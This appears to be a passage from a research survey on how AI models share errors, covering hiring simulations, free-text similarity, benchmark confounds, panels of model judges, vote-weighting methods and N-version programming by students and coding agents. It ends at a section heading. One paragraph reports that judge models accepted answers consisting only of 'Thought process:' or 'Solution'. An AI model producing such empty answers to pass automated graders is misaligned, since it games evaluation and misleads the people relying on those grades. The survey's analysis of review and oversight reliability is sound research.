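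In a second test, 30 firms each filled one job from 60 applicants, and the results matched Peng and Garg's predictions. The applicants who found jobs came closest to their first choice when all firms shared one model. But firms that shared a model were worse at hiring the people whom the human raters had scored highest than firms in any other arrangement that used models. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job under random rankings, but only about twice as likely under a shared model.

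Firms did best when they used the latest models. These models were more correlated than a random selection, but they were also more accurate, and accuracy mattered more than diversity in this market.

### Overlap in open-ended answers

Reviewers write comments instead of choosing between options, so overlap in free text is relevant too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They measured how close two answers were in meaning by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent text. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

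Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They point out that the study compared its results only with pairs of answers to different requests, which score about 0.11 because they have no topic in common. They computed a stricter baseline from answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8 for repeated answers from one model, under settings meant to increase variety. Some excess repetition therefore remains, but much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same question. Neither team has a usable sample of human answers, and people might also mostly compare time to a river.

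Rewording a prompt can make the answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in more adventurous ways, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that give similar answers also make similar mistakes. They collected answers to the same 100 requests from 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, and compared them with the models' errors on ten benchmarks. Pairs whose answers were close in meaning shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers were far apart.

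A different measure of similarity did predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program, which saves more space when two texts have patterns in common, and removed the similarity that comes only from using the same characters. Excess shared failure was 48% lower in the most distant pairs than in the closest. The association had the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was statistically clear on only four individually. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models that are distant by this measure makes a better panel.

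### Can the benchmark itself create the overlap?

The most worrying claim in this research is that better models share more of their errors. Three features of benchmarks could produce that pattern even if better models shared no more blind spots than weaker ones.

Answer keys contain mistakes. If the key lists B but the correct answer is C, every good model answers C, and the benchmark records a shared error. Suppose 3% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and models otherwise err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly. The table shows how often two models would appear to make the same mistake when both are scored as wrong.

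| | Both models truly right on 60% | Both models truly right on 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All keys correct | 33% | 33% |
| 3% of keys wrong | 36% | 89% |

A few wrong answer keys hardly affect the results of weak models, because their real errors far outnumber the correct answers marked wrong. For strong models, these false errors outnumber the real ones. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues corrected for this, and it could account for a large part of the rise in error overlap that both report. The résumé scores have the same problem. If a human rater misjudges a résumé, every accurate model appears to err in the same direction, and these shared errors make up a larger part of the total for better models.

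Tempting wrong options have a similar effect. Suppose one question in ten has a wrong option that every model has an 80% chance of choosing. On the other questions, weak models err 40% of the time and strong models 5%, independently and with evenly spread wrong answers. Two weak models would then give the same wrong answer on 54% of the questions they both miss, and two strong models on 98%, although both kinds choose the tempting option equally often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and CAPA's expected agreement also assumes an even spread.

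Uneven difficulty matters most for CAPA. On a four-option test where 80% of the questions are easy, two models that answer the easy questions correctly 60% of the time and guess on the hard ones have a CAPA of 0.04. If they improve to 95% on the easy questions and still guess on the hard ones, their CAPA rises to 0.31. It rises because the models have become more alike in which questions they can answer, not because they have acquired a shared misconception.

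Goel and colleagues checked for the effect of difficulty by grouping questions by how many models got them right. They found nearly the same CAPA in each group, with a slight increase for the hardest, and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. In the example, however, CAPA is exactly 0 within both the easy and the hard questions, and is 0.31 only when the two are combined. Similar CAPA across difficulty groups therefore can't exclude this explanation. Excluding it would require examining the capability trend separately within each group.

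To account for tempting wrong options, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide, and so how often each pair of models should coincide by chance. Shared failure still exceeded that baseline by about 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. But the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, which doesn't allow for some questions being harder than others. The two stronger models in the difficulty example would score 0.11 on this measure without sharing any misconception. Tieman and Markou also held capability constant, so their result doesn't show whether better models share more errors.

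A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. After correcting for any preference for certain answer positions, it found that the models shared some wrong answers, often given with high confidence. All four models got the same six questions wrong. The paper names flawed questions as one possible cause, but the sample is too small to support further conclusions.

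| Study | Wrong answer keys | Tempting wrong options | Uneven difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Not controlled | Not controlled | Partly, by counting only joint errors |
| Goel and colleagues | Not controlled | Not controlled | Checked, but not conclusively |
| Tieman and Markou | Partly, because bad keys also raise the baseline | Controlled for each question | Not controlled |
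| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* | Named as a possible cause | Only position preferences | Partly, by counting only joint errors |

Position preferences can also mislead. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that overall skill did not explain. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Such preferences should mostly affect models that are guessing, so they would tend to increase agreement among weak models and partly hide any rise in agreement as accuracy improves.

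### Tests without answer options

Some recent studies avoid multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had 15 small models estimate quantities, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. Even without a list of options to choose from, the models tended to miss in the same direction. Repeated estimates from one model correlated more strongly, with medians between 0.76 and 0.92, so a second model still added some new information.

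Error correlations are higher for forecasts of real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But if the error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), the shared outcome makes errors correlate even when the forecasts are independent. On events that happen half the time, two forecasters who know nothing and guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have errors correlated at 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 on such questions is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike.

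*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions and compares the overlap in errors with the result of an actual vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, which probably contributed, but weak models can also outvote a strong one when their errors are independent. It also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and treats this as a sign of the group's collective knowledge. If the questions had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on about 98.7% of them.

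### What the overlap means for choosing a reviewer

The three objections don't matter equally for code review. Wrong answer keys record errors that the models never made, so a team should discount any overlap that comes from them. Tempting options affect which wrong answer a model gives, which matters less when the only wrong verdict on a fault is to pass it. Uneven difficulty still matters, because if two reviewers both miss the double charge, it gets through whether they missed it because it was hard to spot or because they had learned the same bad habit.

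Even if better models share more of their errors, a team can still be safer using them than weaker ones. Suppose that two older reviewers each miss 30% of faults with an error correlation of 0.3, and two newer ones each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.6. The second reviewer catches 49% of what the first one missed in the older pair and only 36% in the newer pair, but both reviewers miss just 6.4% of faults in the newer pair, compared with 15.3% in the older one.

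## How many independent votes a panel of models contains

In 2024, automatic grading of a language model's answers usually relied on one large model as the judge, most often GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed a panel of smaller models from different families instead. Across six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards related models, and cost less than a seventh as much. But a panel can beat one large judge even if its members often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often they do.

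### Nine judges and a simulated panel

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge answered a short prompt, without the tools or code access that a reviewer agent might have.

In the main dataset, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A second dataset, SNLI, uses the same task with other sentences. In a third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two explanations better fits a pair of events. People disagree about cases such as whether "a man is playing guitar on a stage" implies that he has an audience, so all three datasets include labels from 100 people for every item. Kohli treated the most common label as correct and sampled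 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares from the items on which people agreed most, moderately and least. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two AI answers.

For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors, and put the average into the formula for the effective number of votes, n_eff. To find out what the dependence cost in accuracy, Kohli then simulated a panel of independent judges:

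1. Sort the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and each group, count how often the judge gave each label when a given label was correct.
3. For each item, draw nine votes at random from those frequencies, one per judge, and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times.

The simulated judges make the same kinds of error as the real ones, at the same rates, and also err more often on disputed items. Their errors are otherwise independent. Kohli calls the difference in accuracy between the simulated and real panels the Condorcet gap.

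### What the nine votes were worth

| Dataset | Average φ | n_eff | Real panel | Simulated independent panel | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The nine judges amounted to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on every dataset, and the Condorcet gap ranged from 7 to 22 percentage points. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the other three datasets.

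On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, the judges also chose the same wrong label, so unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

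The 51 items also allow a rough estimate of how the panel would perform if any judge could block a change. If every wrong verdict were a missed fault, the panel of nine would miss 5.1% of faults, compared with 32.5% for an average judge alone. Between two and three independent judges would do as well. This estimate leaves out false alarms, and Kohli warns that the correlation may be different in code review.

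Most of the benefit came from the first few judges. Panels of five had an average n_eff of 1.96, and at the same average correlation, adding more judges could never raise it above 2.56. Kohli recommends treating a panel's results with caution if n_eff is less than half the number of judges. That rule is hard to apply across panels of different sizes. At a correlation of 0.39, a panel of three passes and a panel of nine fails, although the larger panel has more effective votes.

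### Prompts, reasoning and model families

On the same MNLI items, n_eff changed little with a reworded prompt (2.17), answer options in reverse order (2.15), or more randomness in the judges' sampling (2.17). Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, lowered n_eff to 1.94, and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation separately.

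Judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others, by 0.047 on average. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the panel contained only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, so it is weak evidence about families in general. On RewardBench, the same two pairs were more correlated than others by 0.109.

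Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found a much stronger family effect than Kohli did. They tested twelve models, five of them from OpenAI, on medical exam questions converted to true-or-false form. Correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between the models that their method selected from different families. Their scale gives higher values than φ, so only the contrast between same-family and cross-family correlations is comparable with Kohli's result. Using models from different companies probably helps, but how much varies with the task and the models, and a lot of correlation can remain.

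### Disputed answers and the choice of comparison

Some of the "errors" in Kohli's study are matters of interpretation. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the supposedly correct label. On about half of those 51 items, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction". If the judges share a broad understanding of what counts as a contradiction, the study records each resulting disagreement with the human majority as a shared error. Disputed labels can't fully explain the shared errors, though, because n_eff was still only 2.67 on the 179 clearest items.

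The comparison with the best single judge also needs care, because Kohli used the known answers to identify that judge. Chance can't easily explain the best judge's 6.5-point lead on SNLI, but it could explain part of the 2.5-point lead on AlphaNLI. The best judge also changed from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it was right on only 68.3% of items, compared with 72.0% for the panel, which beat the average of its members by 4.5 points. A team with no labelled examples can't tell which judge is best, so a panel protects it against a poor choice, even when the votes are far from independent.

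Kohli also reports an n_eff of 4.0 to 5.8 for people, about twice the figure for models. Kohli calculated this by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100 available, treating the annotators as interchangeable, rather than by testing actual groups of people. Using ten voters instead of nine raises n_eff slightly, and at the same correlations nine people would have an n_eff of 3.9 to 5.5. A more serious problem is that careless answers also raise n_eff, because random slips rarely coincide. The comparison shows that the models' errors overlap more than those in the pooled human labels, but not that nine people would reach better verdicts.

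All of Kohli's judges predate 2026. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, on the same three human-labelled datasets. The panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, no more than Kohli's panel, which had less than a third as many judges. These figures imply average correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, all higher than Kohli's. Only 42 of the 496 pairs of judges came from the same company, too few to explain the higher correlations even if all of them had erred identically. One possible reason is that disputed labels, like wrong answer keys on benchmarks, make up a larger share of better judges' errors.

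Li and colleagues also show that the count depends on what the panel is for. When people split 60 to 40 on an item, a panel that splits the same way matches human opinion perfectly, even though 40% of its members count as wrong. By this standard, the 32 judges came as close to the full set of human labels as 2.3 randomly drawn people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. But Li and colleagues prove that this variety can increase while the panel moves further from human opinion, so a high value doesn't guarantee a better panel. A team whose reviewers only flag or pass a change will usually want the first measure, which is based on right and wrong verdicts.

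### Two ways to allow for difficulty

Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the Condorcet gap on MNLI to some items being harder than others. With ten difficulty groups instead of three, the share rises to 13.5%. In a separate test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

But all these tests measure difficulty by how much people disagree. A sentence that people find easy may be hard for language models, and Kohli's method then treats the models' shared failure as dependence. The Condorcet gap is a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy the panel loses because its members fail on the same items, but it doesn't show how much of that loss comes from shared training.

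In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology and psychology. For each pair of models, they rated a question's difficulty by how many of the other 16 got it wrong, and estimated how often each member of the pair fails at each level of difficulty. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the rate of joint failure expected if the models were independent, and any excess suggests dependence. Their first index gives more weight to joint failures on easy questions, because difficulty is a weaker explanation for those. A second index measures how often two models choose the same wrong option, after adjusting for how often the other models chose each option.

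The ten pairs with the most excess joint failures contained only Llama and Qwen models. Six paired models from the same family, and four paired a Llama model with a Qwen model. The pairs that most often chose the same wrong option were more mixed, and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet with GPT-5. Kuai and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Their adjustment places every question on a single difficulty scale, so two older models that were both unusually weak in biology could appear dependent without sharing an origin.

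This audit errs in the opposite direction from Kohli's test. If all 18 models share a blind spot, every question that exposes it looks difficult, and the index misses most of the overlap. The audit can show which models are unusually similar to each other, but not how much all 18 have in common.

The two indices also predicted where judges were too generous. With three models acting as judges, a "correct" verdict tended to be less reliable when the judged model's failures resembled the judge's own. The rank correlations were about 0.5, and about 0.45 on a separate set of mathematics problems. Plain error correlation predicted almost nothing in either test. However, the first index's correlation for mathematics depends on how heavily the index weights easy questions. It was 0.44 at the weight Kuai and colleagues highlight, but 0.03 without weighting and at most 0.28 at every heavier weight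 they tried.

### The error floor

If judges are correlated, perhaps a better rule than majority voting could recover some of the lost accuracy. Turkmen and colleagues derived how far any rule can go when the judges are equally accurate and equally correlated. In their model, each judge has a hidden score on every question, made up of a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. A judge errs when its score falls below a threshold. Let ε be a judge's error rate and r the correlation between two judges' hidden scores. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ as its inverse, the lowest possible error rate for an unlimited number of judges is:

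Error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r)

The average r on the medical questions was 0.55. If each judge errs on 25% of questions, the floor at that correlation is 18%. On film reviews, where the models had to tell praise from criticism, the average r was 0.90. If each judge errs on 6% of reviews, the floor is about 5%.

A plain majority vote also reaches this floor as the panel grows. When judges are interchangeable, the votes don't show which ones to trust, so a more sophisticated rule has no extra information to use.

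Kohli's main dataset allows a rough check of the formula. The average judge erred on 32.5% of items, and the average φ of 0.391 corresponds to an r of about 0.59. With these values, the formula gives an error floor of 27.7%, and the panel of nine had an error rate of 28.0%. The match is partly luck, since the formula assumes two possible answers and MNLI has three. Still, it suggests that adding more judges of the same kind would barely reduce the panel's error rate.

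### Why weighting recovered little

Real judges aren't perfectly interchangeable, so weighting their votes might still help. Kohli tried three methods.

Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method for combining judges' answers, does not require known correct answers. It starts with provisional answers, which can come from a majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the judges who appear more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The method assumes that judges err independently once the correct answer is fixed. If most of them share a mistake, the provisional answer is wrong, and the method counts a correct dissent as an error. On MNLI, it scored 70.7%, below the majority vote's 72.0%. On AlphaNLI, it beat the majority vote by 89.5% to 88.7% and closed 10.5% of the Condorcet gap.

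The second method weighted each judge by its accuracy, which requires labelled examples. It scored 72.2% on MNLI and did not change accuracy on the other three datasets. Weighting could change little on MNLI because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. If weights are proportional to accuracy, the five weakest judges together outweigh the four strongest, so weighting cannot overturn a five-vote majority. With three possible labels, a label can also win by four votes to three, and weighting cannot overturn that result either. The weights could only break ties, which occurred on 11 of 1,000 items.

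Kohli's third method used the correlations between judges to avoid relying heavily on judges that were correlated with each other. It raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench, closing about a fifth of the gap, but lowered it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Kohli considers the method unstable.

Kohli concludes from these tests that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel that contains only about two, but this goes further than the evidence. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have closed 46% of the Condorcet gap. This scheme needs labelled examples, but so did the accuracy weights. A low n_eff does not limit what a team can gain by relying on a judge it knows to be better.

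Kuai and colleagues report a larger gain from weighting. They combined the verdicts of GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model, using weights that favoured accurate judges and penalised dependent ones. On questions they had not used to set the weights, accuracy rose from 84.7% with majority voting to 88.2%. Weighting by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so penalising dependence added only 0.1 percentage points. With three judges, a weighted vote can differ from a simple majority only if one judge outweighs the other two combined, so the improvement over majority voting must have come from following one judge regardless of the other two.

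### Separating quality from shared bias

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had more success using judges' numerical scores instead of their votes. Their method is designed to find confounders, meaning anything other than quality that moves several judges' scores together, such as the length of an answer. It measures how each pair of judges' scores vary together after accounting for the other judges, then separates this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many of them. By default, it treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as confounders. A second version, for yes-or-no judgements and preferences, also uses patterns across three groups of judges, and neither version needs correct answers.

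Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On six datasets with numerical ratings, it had a lower error than every alternative. The largest reduction was 26.8%, relative to majority voting. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, the reduction ranged from 3% to 25%. On six classification and preference datasets, the second version of CARE beat all seven other methods on five, while the first version did worse than majority voting on three. Dawid–Skene's results again varied widely, from 10.5 points above majority voting to 15 points below it.

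CARE also helped against a trick that exploits a weakness many judges share. Some judges accept an answer that consists only of a phrase that usually introduces good reasoning. When the whole answer was "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE never did. When it was "Solution", the majority vote accepted it 56% of the time and CARE 37%.

Kohli predicted that methods like CARE would hit the same limit as the others, but did not test them. The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Numerical scores carry more information than single labels, and small judges may have biases that are easier to detect. Zhao and colleagues also compare CARE with other ways of combining judges. They don't compare it with the best judge alone, which is the comparison in which Kohli's panel did worst.

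The method's main weakness is that it assumes quality affects the scores more than anything else does. If length affects the judges' scores more than correctness does, CARE will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when this is a risk. No such method can detect a fault that doesn't affect the scores. If every reviewer gives the change with the double charge a high score because they all missed the possibility of a repeated request, the scores will look the same as for sound code.

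### Choosing members instead of adding them

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models err independently and a team can use only k of them, it should choose the k most accurate. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model may add more than a more accurate one. Their selection method starts with the most informative model, then repeatedly adds whichever model contributes the most new information about the correct answers.

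On the medical questions, selecting models by accuracy alone put OpenAI models in the first four places. The information-based method chose two OpenAI models, then one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. On held-out questions, its five-model panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of about 16.9% in one of the runs, so the information-based panel improved on it only slightly.

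Putting variety ahead of accuracy worked less well. One alternative rule penalised models for giving similar answers, and its second choice was a small Llama model that was right on only 66% of questions. The error rate of the panels chosen by this rule levelled off at around 17.3%.

Li and colleagues searched more widely, testing every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges on the three language datasets and a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight combinations of panel size and dataset, some panels beat the most accurate individuals on both accuracy and variety of errors. Replacing at most two members was enough to raise accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The replacements ranked 11th or lower individually, and the models they replaced were all in the top seven. However, Li and colleagues chose and evaluated these panels on the same items. With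 thousands of possible replacements and only 1,000 items, some of the improvement is probably luck, so a team that selects reviewers this way should expect a smaller gain on new work.

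## Redundant programs written by people and by coding agents

The judges in Kohli's panel answered questions on which people often disagree. Programs allow a cleaner test because researchers can check outputs against a trusted reference program and repeat the comparison a million times. Since the 1980s, they have used such tests to find out whether programmers who work separately make independent errors.

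The method under test was N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee's model describes. Separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the versions vote on each output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978. Avizienis later said its "fundamental conjecture" was that independent programming makes similar errors at the same point unlikely.

By the mid-1980s, real systems relied on that conjecture. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Some proponents expected to save money on testing, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

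### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the conjecture with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, evaluate fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

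Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Every student got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. A single wrong result counted as a failure. They estimated that this many inputs represented about twenty years of use.

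Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. To find how many such inputs to expect if failures were independent, one uses the individual failure rates to calculate the probability that at most one program fails on an input, subtracts it from 1, and multiplies by a million. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the result at 127. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

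A shared university did not explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the common faults, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

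Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the code.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They said that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diverse solutions. They also pointed to their own study at UCLA, which had found very few identical faults.

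About five years after first presenting their results, the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Its specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less freedom. A larger NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. It used a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics worked on it.

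The UCLA figures even slightly support the other side. The programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair. Testing and inspection after acceptance found eleven more, again including one identical pair. The numbers are small, but they fit the 1986 paper's suggestion that testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

Another objection concerned the definition of failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the faulty versions make similar errors, since otherwise the voter finds no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. They are right about an aircraft that needs continuous control, but Joseph's distinction matters a good deal when the system can safely stop, as with the Swedish signals.

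The experiment used students and one small problem, and the reply does not remove those limits. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that designers should not calculate reliability as if versions failed independently.

According to the reply, an average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and an average majority of three failed on 0.004%, so voting still removed about 94% of failures. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a majority of three would have failed on about one in a million inputs. The actual rate was more than thirty times as high.

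Engineers drew different conclusions from these mixed results. Hatton (1997) reanalysed the students' results in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*. The published article, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, concludes that several versions are more reliable than one good one and worth the cost in the long run. In *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, Pike (2009) accepted some gain but thought it too small to justify the cost. He cited a 2001 analysis by Lui Sha, who found that a team with a fixed budget almost always does better to spend it all on one program.

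US regulators interpret their standard for critical aircraft systems as allowing at most one failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can establish that redundant programs fail independently at such low rates.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Coding agents have made redundant programs cheaper to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 combinations of agent and model, including versions of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Each combination attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed all 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five crashed, and four gave a wrong answer.

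The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million inputs. They also simulated all 17,296 possible majority votes of three programs.

| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Failures of an average program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
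| The same if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Failures of an average majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', and fewer inputs made two or more programs fail, but voting helped the agents' programs less. The count of joint failures doesn't show why, because each input counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty.

The published totals are exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on ten more. There would then be 429 inputs with joint failures. Of the possible triples of programs, 5,406 would contain at least two of the 18 and 46 would contain both of the others, leaving 11,844 triples with no failures, which is the number Ron and colleagues report. Among the students' programs, by contrast, no more than eight ever failed on the same input.

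On this reading, the average program's 387 failures consist of 157 on the common 419 inputs, 209 from the other mistakes of one very poor program, and 21 from everything else. Majority voting removes nearly all of the last two groups but reduces the first only from 157 to 131. Most of the fall from 387 to 131 therefore comes from outvoting one bad program. Discarding that program, without any voting, would have lowered the average for single programs to 173.

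The count of 11,844 failure-free triples also overstates the benefit of voting, because 10,296 of them contain at least two of the 27 programs that never failed on their own. Those triples could not lose a vote, whatever the third program did. Voting had to mask failures in only the other 1,548. A program picked at random had a 56% chance of never failing, and a triple picked at random had a 68% chance. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The result shows a real gain, but a modest one on the faults that the programs shared.

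### Where the agents went wrong

Most of the shared failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents wrote programs that calculate the circle passing through all three points. But when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes wrongly report that the points do not fit. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. The eleven Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests did not fail on any input.

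Agents got nine conditions wrong. In their analysis, Ron and colleagues attribute two of these errors to the specification, which contradicts the claim in their introduction that most errors stem from weaknesses in the specification. They attribute others to the programs, including the circle mistake, a wrong formula, a missing check on whether a condition applies, and the use of a line segment where the specification requires an infinite line.

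The two exceptions involve comparing angles at limited precision, where two formulas that are equivalent in exact arithmetic give different answers in borderline cases. The students' cosine fault was much the same, and Knight and Leveson attributed it to a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Whether to blame such a fault on the specification or on its reader is partly a matter of judgement. One more sentence in the specification might have prevented it in either experiment.

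Thomas (2026) suggests in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* that language models may share weaknesses for the same reason that similarly taught people do. The circle mistake is consistent with that, but it could also have arisen because some parts of the task are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that such differences in difficulty would lead even programmers with nothing in common to fail in the same places. The experiment produced only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so it cannot show how often a given agent would repeat its mistake.

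### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

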